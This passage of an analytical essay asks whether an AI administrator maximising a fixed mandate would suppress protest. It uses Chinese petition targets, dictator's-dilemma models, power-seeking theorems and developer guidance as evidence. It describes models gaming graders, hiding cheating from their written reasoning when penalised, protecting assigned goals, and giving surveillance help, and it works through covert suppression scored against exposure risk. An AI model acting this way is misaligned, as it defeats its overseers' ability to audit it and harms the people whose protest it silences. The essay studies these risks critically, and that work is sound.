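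Yao also points out that officials would have reason to intercept petitioners even without a ranking, since many petitions accuse local governments of wrongdoing. Some of the suppression in the 2000s was therefore probably self-protection. But officials were slow to collect petitioners from Majialou until the monthly circulars began, which suggests that the ranking also had an effect.

The current rules, the Regulations on Petition Work (2022), were issued jointly by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. They ban retaliation against petitioners and penalise officials who conceal urgent petitions. They also require a yearly assessment of how well each area handles petitions, which counts in judging the area's leaders. The assessment's stated goal is to solve problems lawfully, promptly and locally. Yet the regulations also direct townships and villages to try to keep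 disputes from reaching higher levels, and they hold officials responsible if a large group petition gets out of hand. In the same year, the State Bureau issued trial rules for petitioners to rate how officials had handled their cases.

The old target survives in at least some places. For *Engagement without Resolution*, He (2025) interviewed more than 60 officials in one district of a large eastern city in 2022 and 2023. The district's hard targets still included the number of non-normal petitions that reached higher levels, although complainants' satisfaction now counted too. The lowest-ranking officials had to answer for most complaints but had little power to resolve them. One asked a district department to use its legal powers in a dispute and received a letter ordering the official's own office to fix the problem by a deadline. He warns that such officials may exaggerate their burdens.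 In a review of its own performance in 2022, Beijing's petition office lists special plans for persuading petitioners to go home around the Winter Olympics, the annual session of parliament and the Party Congress.

Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) report in *Mechanical Responsiveness* that officials are now also appraised on how fast they handle online petitions, how many they reply to, how often people petition again and how satisfied petitioners are. Replies have become faster. But in 861 petitions from one urban district, 86 per cent of the replies that directly addressed the problem went to people with questions about policies and procedures, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn baby. Hu and colleagues conclude that local officials mainly try to satisfy their superiors. The new indicators help people who only need information quickly, but someone whose house has been demolished may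 get nothing more than a quick reply.

### When a target produces answers

Pressure from above can also make officials more helpful. Chen, Pan and Xu tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), a field experiment that Jinwen Wu of Stanford University has since replicated from the original data. The researchers posted a request on the government web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties for help applying for Dibao, the minimum-income benefit. They randomly assigned each county one of four versions: a plain request, or the same request with a hint that people might take collective action, a threat to complain to higher authorities, or a claim of loyalty to the Communist Party.

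About 32 per cent of counties replied to the plain request. The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10.1 percentage points and the threat to complain raised it by 8.3. The claim of loyalty raised it by 4 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the extra replies were useful. About 25 per cent of counties gave full, direct information on how to apply after a hint of collective action, compared with about 18 per cent after a plain request.

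This is good evidence that officials who fear protest will sometimes respond to the person making the threat. But the experiment measured replies, not whether anyone received the benefit. The request was also very easy to answer. County governments already had to offer Dibao, and an official could explain the procedure in a few sentences without admitting a mistake or giving anyone else a new claim.

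The same target can therefore lead an official to answer some petitioners and suppress others. Suppose an official loses 10 points for every petition that reaches Beijing, and can always prevent one by either satisfying or intercepting the petitioner. Interception uses up 2 points. One petitioner wants to know how to claim a benefit, and a reply would use up 0.1 points, so the official replies. Another wants a new house to replace one that the county demolished, which would use up 50 points, so the official intercepts this petitioner.

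Suppose a new law raises the penalty for interception, so that intercepting a petitioner uses up 12 points. The official will no longer intercept the second petitioner, but will not build the house either, because accepting the petition loses only 10 points. The petitioner can go to Beijing but still has no house. To get the grievance settled, the government would have to make settling it easier for the official or leaving it unsettled more damaging.

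Officials are most likely to answer a grievance when they have the power to do so and when answering it sets no expensive precedent and exposes nobody important. They are most likely to suppress it when these conditions are not met and their superiors ignore how they keep the numbers down. A serious enough threat can also change what officials do. An official told He that local governments sometimes made extra concessions in exchange for the petitioner's silence after a case had reached Beijing, and that this taught people to make trouble.

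### What carries over to an AI administrator

Superiors counted petitions, so the petition targets penalised protest directly and gave officials a stronger reason to suppress it than a mandate that never mentions protest would. A Chinese county leader was penalised for every non-normal petition that was registered, even if it had no chance of changing anything, whereas the flood-barrier administrator could ignore such a petition. The Chinese case is therefore good evidence about mandates that penalise unrest, but only indirect evidence about a mandate to build a barrier.

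An AI administrator that lost points for every registered petition would have the same incentive as these officials. It would compare the same four ways of lowering the number and prefer interception or deletion whenever these saved more points than settling the grievance. If it ran the register itself, it might not need to bribe anyone to delete a record.

Other parts of this case depend on the officials being human. They did not believe that the number of petitions was all that mattered, and some acknowledged that repression would cause serious problems. They treated the target as fixed because they could not change it. Many would probably have welcomed its removal, which an administrator with a fixed objective would treat as a loss. The officials pursued the target so hard because they feared for their careers, whereas an AI administrator would need no such fear because it would pursue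 its score by design.

Some of the differences make suppression less likely. Software has no past bribes to hide, so it would lack that motive for suppression, although it might still have reason to conceal errors if admitting them put its mandate at risk. It does not get tired and could fully answer thousands of petitioners on the day they wrote, which would make complaints easier to resolve when the petitioner only needed information. It also would not be transferred to another county in three years, so it would have more reason to consider the lasting resentment that repression causes, provided that resentment could eventually affect its score.

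Officials' sympathy and refusal are harder to replace. The officials who let petitioners go outside Majialou may have been lazy, sympathetic or unimpressed by the rules. Whatever their reason, they weakened an order by carrying it out badly, like the reluctant officials in Ritter and Tertytchnaya's model. A program would not weaken its orders in this way.

A government that relies on police and soldiers has to keep them loyal. If it treats them badly, or does too much harm to the communities they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Officers and whole units can also refuse an order, such as one to fire on a crowd. These risks limit what even a dictator can safely command. Machines that watch, identify and arrest people would reduce the number of humans whose consent the government needs, and better forecasts would let it stop a protest before any officer had to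 face a crowd. Citizens could then lose protest as a check on the government even if no law changed.

The Chinese case shows that this human check is often weak. Under enough pressure, local governments found plenty of people willing to watch homes, run black jails and beat strangers for money. Human retrievers also committed abuses that perhaps nobody explicitly ordered, whereas designers could in principle forbid a machine to use violence. Automation would still leave some humans who could refuse, including the engineers who maintain the system and the politicians who can switch it off.

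Human refusal can be a valuable check even if it fails most of the time, provided it works in the worst cases. People are more likely to refuse to shoot a neighbour than to refuse to delete a database record. Automation would therefore probably remove little protection from petitioners whose records a clerk would have deleted for 2,000 yuan, but much more from a crowd that soldiers might have refused to fire on.

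## When would a fixed-objective administrator leave protest alone?

In the flood-barrier example, suppressing the protest has an expected score of 93 and leaving it alone has one of 70. Leaving it alone would score higher if the protest brought information about how to meet the objective that was worth more than 23 points, or if suppression and the resulting backlash together lowered the score by more than the 28 points that suppression saves. Either could happen, and a bold enough population can also get its protest tolerated, as in the simulations by Daymude and colleagues. But an administrator that leaves protest alone for any of these reasons is still maximising its score, so it would suppress the protest if doing so came to score higher.

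### Protest as a source of facts

An authoritarian government has no competitive elections or free press to reveal what is going wrong. *Regularizing Rioting* (Lorentzen, 2013) uses a formal model and a study of China to argue that such a government can benefit from tolerating, and even encouraging, small protests about narrowly economic matters. These protests show which groups have become dangerously discontented, so the government can deal with their complaints. They also help it monitor local officials, whose corruption is hard to see from the capital.

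Lorentzen's model predicts that protest will be most common where discontent is moderate. A simplified calculation, which is not Lorentzen's, gives a similar pattern. Suppose ten firms maintain the pumps in the flood-barrier city. Each firm that does bad work loses the administrator 10 points, and replacing any firm loses it 4. The administrator can't tell which firms are bad, but people with flooded cellars can, and they will protest if allowed.

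| Chance that each firm is bad | Expected loss without protests | Expected loss with protests | Value of the protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 (keep every firm) | 2 | 3 |
| 40% | 40 (keep or replace every firm) | 16 | 24 |
| 90% | 40 (replace every firm) | 36 | 4 |

Protesters have little to reveal when almost every firm is good, and the administrator doesn't need their complaints when almost every firm is bad, because it would replace all the firms anyway. In between, the protests are worth 24 points. If the administrator had to either allow all protest in the city or suppress all of it, it would now allow protest, which scores 94 points compared with 93 for suppression.

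A government facing very high discontent has another reason to suppress protest, because many small protests could merge into a large one. Lorentzen concludes that a rise in protest doesn't necessarily mean people are angrier or the regime is weaker. It may even mean discontent has fallen far enough for the government to risk listening to protesters.

News of protests can be useful to a government too. Huang, Boranbay-Akan and Huang (2016), in *Media, Protest Diffusion, and Authoritarian Resilience*, model a regime that lets the media report protests against local officials. The reports may set off protests elsewhere, but these reveal more grievances, and officials who expect a protest have a reason to behave better. Similarly, a pump firm might do better work if it knew its customers could protest.

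### Allowing one protest and suppressing another

The administrator will rarely have to choose between all protest and none. It could allow the protests about pumps, which bring it 24 points, and suppress the one about the barrier. Its expected score would then be 117, compared with 94 if it tolerated every protest.

Chinese censors seem to make a similar distinction. King and colleagues found that the censors concentrated on collective action. Later studies, reviewed by Talgatova (2026) in *Information Control in Autocracies*, show that censors also remove challenges to the Communist Party's political primacy, even when a post doesn't help anyone to organise. They are more permissive about some criticism of the government's performance. Such criticism is mostly information about means, while a challenge to the Party's primacy is closer to a protest against the mandate.

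Residents who saw the barrier's opponents lose their permits might also stop complaining about the pumps, depriving the administrator of useful information. In this example, it would still suppress the barrier protest unless those complaints stopped almost entirely. Even if residents reported on only one firm in ten, suppression would score 95.4, compared with 94 for leaving the protest alone. If the complaints were worth more, say 60 points, the administrator would leave the protest alone once it expected suppression to silence more than about 38 per cent of them.

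### The dictator's dilemma

In late 1989, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in another city. Party officials had assembled the crowd, so he had good reason to expect applause, but people jeered. He and his wife were dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the episode to introduce a problem that Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say what they think of him, so a powerful dictator has reason to feel insecure.

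Gehlbach and colleagues point out that repression also protects the ruler directly, because a standing security force can stop a revolt early. Their model includes both effects. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular ruler is more likely to see it when repression is higher, because frightened people pretend to support him. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, which is easier in a more repressive state. If he doesn't mobilise and the opposition challenges him, he survives only if he is popular.

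For example, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular. Staying in power is worth 1 to him, and challenging him costs the opposition 0.3. Let a single number *r*, between 0 and 1, measure repression. An unpopular ruler sees false support with probability *r*, and mobilising costs 1 − *r*. If the public shows discontent, the ruler always mobilises. If it shows support, both sides must decide how far to believe it:

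| Repression (*r*) | Chance that apparent support is genuine | What happens when the public shows support | Ruler's expected payoff overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 87% | Ruler does nothing, and nobody challenges him | 0.51 |
| 0.28 | 70% | Ruler does nothing, and nobody challenges him | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 57% | Ruler does nothing, and the opposition challenges him | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 43% | Ruler mobilises anyway | 0.90 |

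The dilemma appears in the third row. The ruler can spend resources on a mobilisation he may not need, or gamble that the applause is sincere. He gambles, as Ceauşescu did, and is worse off than he would have been with less repression. In the last row, he knows even less about what people think but gets the highest payoff, because mobilising takes so few resources that he no longer needs to know.

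The dilemma therefore supports tolerance only while repression takes considerable resources. An AI administrator that could suppress protest with almost no effort would be in the position of the ruler in the last row. The model also leaves out the information a government loses when people stay silent, because its ruler wants only to stay in power. An administrator that has barriers to build still needs to know whether the pumps work.

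Rulers can also find substitutes for free speech. Gehlbach and colleagues show that a partly rigged election can ease the dilemma if the ruler sometimes loses when he is unpopular, because a victory is then believable enough to deter a challenge. When building a repressive state is neither very easy nor very hard, a ruler who can hold such elections chooses more repression than he would without them. In an earlier version, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) found that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship he wants.

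*Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, a replication that confirms the mathematics, notes that the model uses one number for both how hard it is to mobilise and how unreliable public support is. Secret surveillance could make mobilising harder without making public support less reliable, because residents who didn't know that the administrator was reading their messages would go on writing honestly.

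### Training a censor on a silent public

Self-censorship also affects censorship software, which learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples. People who fear punishment write few such posts, and censors delete many of those that do appear. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, scored with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. AI trained to censor became less accurate as existing repression increased. The loss was greatest in political crises, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves and the government most needed the censor. Adding more posts from the same censored source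 made little difference.

Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors don't control, improved accuracy significantly. They contained kinds of criticism missing from Weibo. Law is more doubtful, because the puns and coded phrases people use inside China are rare on foreign platforms, and reports that outside data don't fully fill the gap. An AI administrator in one city could try the same remedy by learning from protests in other cities. Residents who objected to a barrier elsewhere would have used many of the same arguments, though they wouldn't have used the local footpath's nickname.

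Yang's experiment measured how well AI censors, not how well a government informed by AI governs. An administrator that wanted a better censor would have some reason to let people speak freely for a while, but only to collect examples. It would have a stronger reason to keep listening if censorship also kept it from learning facts it needed for the barrier. If residents stopped writing about cracked walls because posts about the building site were often deleted, the administrator might learn too late that the ground was moving.

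### Ten real threats in a million people

To suppress only dangerous protest, an administrator has to decide who is dangerous. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that this leads to a "calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts risk needs a threshold above which it flags a person. With a low threshold it flags many innocent people, who may then turn against the government, and with a high one it misses real opponents.

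In their example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time about threats and innocent people alike. It will probably catch all ten threats, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the innocent people, or about 10,000. Only about one in every thousand people it flags is a threat. The authorities can either ignore the alerts, which wastes the system, or investigate about 10,000 innocent people.

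Suppose the flood-barrier city had a million people and the administrator used this system to find its ten most effective opponents. Stopping them would save 28 points, or 0.0028 points for each false alarm. A police visit to an innocent household could easily lose more than that in officers' time and complaints, but showing the household's posts to fewer people probably would not. The dilemma therefore discourages arrests more than it discourages interference that nobody notices.

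Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 10,000. Adding a second test, as accurate as the original test and with unrelated errors, would cut the 10,000 to about 100. But the errors may well be related, since someone who shares a flat with an organiser could look suspicious on every test.

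A better argument is that people adapt. Once residents learn which words or movements attract attention, they switch to others, and the system's past data become a poor guide. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials distort the data to please their superiors. An AI administrator that collected its own data would avoid some of this distortion, but residents would still try to mislead it.

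The dilemma matters less for open protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. It is much less reliable at finding unknown opponents in a whole population. The organisers of a march put their names on the permit application, and speakers at a public meeting show their faces. An administrator that wanted to obstruct the residents' march would not need to search a million people for its leaders.

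### How suppression can backfire

Suppression can be expensive even before anyone reacts to it. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. It is unclear whether AI has since reduced the total.

The reaction to suppression may then add to its drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes two ways censorship can backfire. In the Streisand effect, an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In the gateway effect, which Hobbs and Roberts identified in 2018, people who find a way around one block gain access to other forbidden material. If the city's app blocked a popular neighbourhood group because of a few posts about the barrier, members who had joined it to swap furniture might move to a service that the administrator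 couldn't read.

Some protesters count on a harsh response. In Glaeser and Sunstein's *A Theory of Civil Disobedience* (2015), the planners of a protest try to influence voters by drawing a large crowd and by provoking the authorities. An administrator that understood this might leave the residents chained to the excavator for an afternoon, since pictures of police dragging them away could harm the barrier project more than the delay would.

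Other research finds that repression causes little backlash, or even reduces support for protesters. Tertytchnaya found that in Russia, refusing permits can make it harder for protesters to win support. Talgatova cites two studies in which disguised repression was more effective at reducing public support for dissidents. *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises work by Zirui Yang, who proposes that people under authoritarian rule often object so little to censorship because censors also remove harmless material, which leads people to see censorship as normal.

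The number of protesters alone can mislead researchers about the effects of repression. *Repression, Response, and Contained Escalation Under "Liberalized" Authoritarianism in Jordan* (2014), which draws on interviews with 57 reform activists, criticises earlier work for concentrating on how severe repression changes the volume of protest and overlooking how activists experience milder methods and change their tactics in response. A city with fewer marches may have more boycotts, or more people who have given up. Talgatova concludes that researchers still don't definitively understand how information control affects public opinion or a regime's stability over the long term.

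Even a large backlash may not defeat a government willing to use enough force. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that after the 2022 protests, Iran installed AI cameras to enforce its headscarf rules, but women kept defying the rules. The cameras didn't prevent millions of people from protesting across the country in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

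These findings suggest that suppression provokes more opposition when people can see it and know who is responsible. The administrator could respond by tolerating protest, but it could also hide the suppression better. Suppose that public anger at discovering the suppression would raise the chance of losing each of the nine other planned barriers by 10 percentage points. Exposure would then lose the administrator 90 points in total. Since secret suppression gains it 23 points, the administrator would leave the residents alone only if it thought the chance of exposure was above about 26 per cent.

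An administrator with one barrier to build and no elections to face might finish before public anger could affect its score. Public anger could lower the score much more if the administrator had barriers planned for the next thirty years.

### The end of zero-covid

China's "zero-covid" policy shows that a government can abandon even a rigid target. For nearly three years, officials used lockdowns, travel restrictions and health codes to try to stop the virus from spreading. In October 2022, banners attacking China's leaders appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, protests broke out in cities across the country, and many people held up blank sheets of paper. Carrozza and colleagues describe a movement that had grown over several months despite extensive censorship and surveillance.

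On 7 December, the government announced the most sweeping relaxation of controls since the pandemic began. Officials who had spoken of a "people's war" against the virus now stressed that it had weakened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of reversal "threshold whiplash", in which controls tighten until the backlash becomes too great, and then the central government abruptly loosens them and uses propaganda to repair the damage.

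The protests were probably not the only reason. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention mounting economic and administrative strain, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed. The government detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests even as it relaxed the health rules, so it had not become more tolerant of protest.

The case is only partly reassuring about an AI administrator with a fixed objective. China's leaders also cared about growth, public order and their own survival, so they could decide that zero infections was no longer worth the harm to the country and drop the target. An administrator whose only objective was to minimise infections could not make that judgement, however many people lost their jobs.

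The administrator might still have relaxed the rules if so many people were breaking lockdown that the rules no longer prevented infections, because enforcing them would then have gained it nothing. It might also have relaxed them if it expected the government to abolish its mandate otherwise. In either case, the protesters would have had to make the policy fail, or come close to it, before their opposition affected the administrator's decision.

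### When the administrator no longer needs the protesters

An administrator that tolerates protest for the information it provides will stop tolerating protest if it can get the same facts elsewhere at a smaller loss to its objective. Suppose it could put a sensor in every pump at a total loss of 2 points. The sensors would reveal the bad firms, so protests about pumps would give it no further useful information. If those protests disrupted other projects enough to justify the effort, it would suppress them too. Governments have long used less technical substitutes. Farrell mentions opinion polls that authoritarian governments commission in private so that officials can learn what the public thinks without the public seeing the results.

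People know things that sensors can't detect. A pump's readings may show that it is running but not that an elderly neighbour is afraid to sleep downstairs. If the mandate counts only flooded cellars, the administrator doesn't need to know about the neighbour, so protest is easier to replace as a source of facts when the objective is narrow.

An administrator that has permitted marches for years could start suppressing them without warning. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) models rulers who choose whether to prevent political action. Rulers who can repress it fully do so, while those with a more moderate capacity may permit open opposition. Even a modest change in that capacity can drastically reverse their policy. The administrator that preferred general tolerance by 94 points to 93 was in a similar position. If suppression took 2 fewer points off its score, it would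 switch to suppressing everything, even though its objective and the residents' behaviour had not changed.

A protest that concerns only the mandate, such as the residents' demand for access to the river, gives the administrator no useful information about how to achieve its objective. The administrator may still leave the residents alone because they have no chance of success or because suppressing them would set back its objective more than the protest would. The residents could improve their position by combining their objection with something the administrator needs. If they alone knew where the ground was soft, and would speak only at a public meeting where they could also talk about the river, the administrator would have to allow the meeting to learn where the soft ground was.

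In the earlier example, those facts were worth 8 points to the administrator, less than the 23 it would gain from suppression. If they were worth 30, it would allow the meeting. It would still give the residents' case for the river no weight in its own decisions, but the council could hear that case and act on it. The administrator would therefore have a reason to look for another way to test the ground.

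## Do real AI systems pursue objectives in this way?

The argument's first premise is that an AI administrator takes whichever action has the highest expected score. The program that redesigned Boston's school day came close to this, but it could only rearrange timetables and could not act against the parents who objected. The AI systems that could understand a protest and respond to it are large language models, which their developers do not direct with a single number. Whether such systems would behave like maximisers is partly a theoretical question and partly a question about how companies train them.

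### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with different goals would seek the same means. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of that claim. Its agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns at least as much total reward as any other. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

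Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which it receives whatever it does next. E takes the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

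The theorems compare a reward function with its reshufflings, which attach the same rewards to different states. They do not show that every goal leads to power-seeking. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in one of two other states, and only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. Shutting down is best in the two where it earns 3, and staying on is best in the other four. If the agent had nine other states to settle in instead of two, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the reshufflings.

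Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. If one action leaves the agent with a copy of every option that a second action would, and perhaps more, the first action tends to be optimal for at least as many reshufflings of the rewards. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive over running straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

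The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite worlds with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe all the relevant facts. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also accept that counting reshufflings ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that doing so may be hard.

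We can also infer little about a known reward function from a theorem about most reward functions. For the flood barrier, we can read the mandate and do the calculation.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- **Goal Realization:** certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
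- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The usual argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on the catastrophic claim, but Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it.

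He first argues, against Turner and colleagues, that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown matters mostly once an agent is already doing something that people want to stop.

He also objects that the result depends on how the modeller draws the states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and two active states remain, ten-twelfths of the reshufflings favour Dreamland. It would be odd to conclude that most AI systems will choose to go there. A sophisticated agent would presumably value all the Dreamland states about equally, but then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would avoid an ordinary shutdown either.

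Finally, an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if someone shuffled them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers is a legitimate reshuffling, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. I find this the most persuasive of the three, because training aims at particular values, however imperfectly.

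The informal case for instrumental convergence assumes that designers will get an AI system's goals wrong. Thorstad agrees that they will to some degree, but a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Disempowering humanity would take a far larger error, such as giving almost no weight to the harm it would cause. He doubts that systems with a good grasp of human morality would make such an error. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model could recognise a terrible plan in conversation, not how a model would act after long training to maximise a score.

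### Protest needs only a local conflict

An AI administrator can have a reason to suppress a protest without having any reason to disempower humanity or seek power in general. It needs a mandate that a particular march threatens and a permit office that it already runs. Anyone who reads the mandate and the permit rules can see the conflict, so the argument does not depend on what most possible goals would favour.

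Some of the sceptics' own findings fit this smaller claim. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow on what agents would pursue if we assume little about their designers. They would preserve their options, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. These aims fall well short of world domination, but the last two give the administrator reasons to suppress a protest against its mandate, because the protest threatens its current goal and makes the future less certain.

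The bank-robbery point still matters, because an incentive leads to suppression only if nothing else outweighs it. In the barrier example, suppression gains 23 points, so an administrator that valued the residents' right to be heard at 24 would not suppress their protest. But an administrator whose mandate counts only the barrier values that right at zero. Thorstad's objection therefore does not refute the conditional argument, but it raises doubt about whether anyone would build such a system.

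Training a model to achieve a high score would not necessarily make it pursue a fixed objective. Thorstad (2024) distinguishes external optimisation, the score that developers reward during training, from internal optimisation, whatever the trained system itself works towards. A model might earn a high score through a mixture of habits, rules and aims, and researchers disagree about whether it would optimise anything internally.

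### Written guidance in place of a number

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is.

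Treating an instruction as a signal of what people value is quite different from treating it as a fixed objective, because a signal can mislead and other evidence can correct it. A model that followed the Spec could read "finish the barrier" as a sign that the council wants a safe city, and ask whether the council also cares about access to the river. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also rules out benefiting humanity as a goal for models to pursue on their own initiative. Models are to follow a chain of command instead.

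The chain of command has its own drawback for protesters. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If a city built a permit office on such a model, the city would be the developer. Residents protesting outside would have no place in the chain, although the value of care covers everyone the model's work affects. The model could faithfully follow the city council's intent and still give the protesters little weight, if the council wanted that.

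Written guidance also affects a model's behaviour only as far as training instils it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the old and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Deciding whether to move a march from Thursday to Saturday because of a football match would be a hard case.

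*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training them. Its highest priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. An AI administrator that followed this priority would not resist an amendment to its mandate, even if the amendment lowered its score.

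In a passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution also compares Claude to a soldier who might "refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If Claude is successfully trained to do this, an AI administrator built on it would restore some of the protection that a city loses when it replaces human officials who might refuse an order.

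This protection would differ from the kind soldiers provide, though, because copies of one model share the same training. They are likely to refuse together or comply together, and a single company can change what they do. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that calling the document a constitution risks obscuring who has the power to shape the model's behaviour. The passage may also not cover quieter forms of suppression, such as an elected council's permit office rescheduling a march, which does not look much like a soldier firing on a crowd.

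### Learning to game the grader

Developers give models written guidance, but they also train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that earns a high score. Models can learn to earn the score without doing the task. Thorstad mentions an early example in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants. Chinese officials did much the same when they paid clerks to delete petitions.

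Thorstad points out that the classic examples involve very simple systems, but far more capable models still do this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to do so.

Google also examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of cheating-related words fell by 61 per cent over the run, while cheating-related features of its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the solution features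 are a fair guide to how often the model cheated, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. The penalty probably caused the change, because the model's use of cheating-related words stayed about the same in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning.

A city could make the same mistake by penalising its administrator whenever the written reasons for a permit decision mentioned the threat to the barrier. The administrator might learn to leave the threat out and keep moving marches to Saturday. An auditor who relied on the written reasons would then think the administrator had improved.

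This evidence shows that training on a score can produce behaviour that the written guidance forbids, but it does not show that current models consistently maximise an objective. A model that exploits a flaw in a coding test may have learned a trick that works on coding tests, without any lasting goal of raising its score everywhere. In some experiments, models have taken harmful steps to protect a goal that researchers assigned them, although the scenarios were often highly artificial.

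Developers also have limited control over which traits a model acquires. In one common training method, a model imitates example answers, often written by another model, its "teacher". Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing examples of an unwanted trait worked surprisingly poorly at keeping it out of the trained model. For some traits, replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the trait, while dropping those prompts altogether did not. A city that trained its administrator on another model's answers could therefore give it traits that nobody had noticed in those answers.

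Researchers have only begun to measure how reinforcement learning makes a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for doing so and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. Nobody can yet tell with confidence from a training score whether the resulting administrator would care about anything besides what the score measures.

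### Requests to monitor protesters

People who want to suppress protest can also ask a model for help. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with requests related to surveillance, including physical monitoring, profiling individuals and censorship. It gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests (60 per cent). It sometimes gave detailed help even when it said it was refusing.

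The figure covers only those 55 requests and is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT would help in general. Hussain chose them to explore what the system could produce, and some could have been ordinary technical tasks. That ambiguity is realistic, since a city's request for a camera network or a crowd forecast would often look ordinary too.

Real users have made such requests. Hussain cites an OpenAI report that in February 2025 the company banned accounts it attributed to China for using ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and pass the findings to Chinese authorities. People had chosen the target, and OpenAI could cut them off once it noticed, but no company could do that to a government running its own copy of a model.

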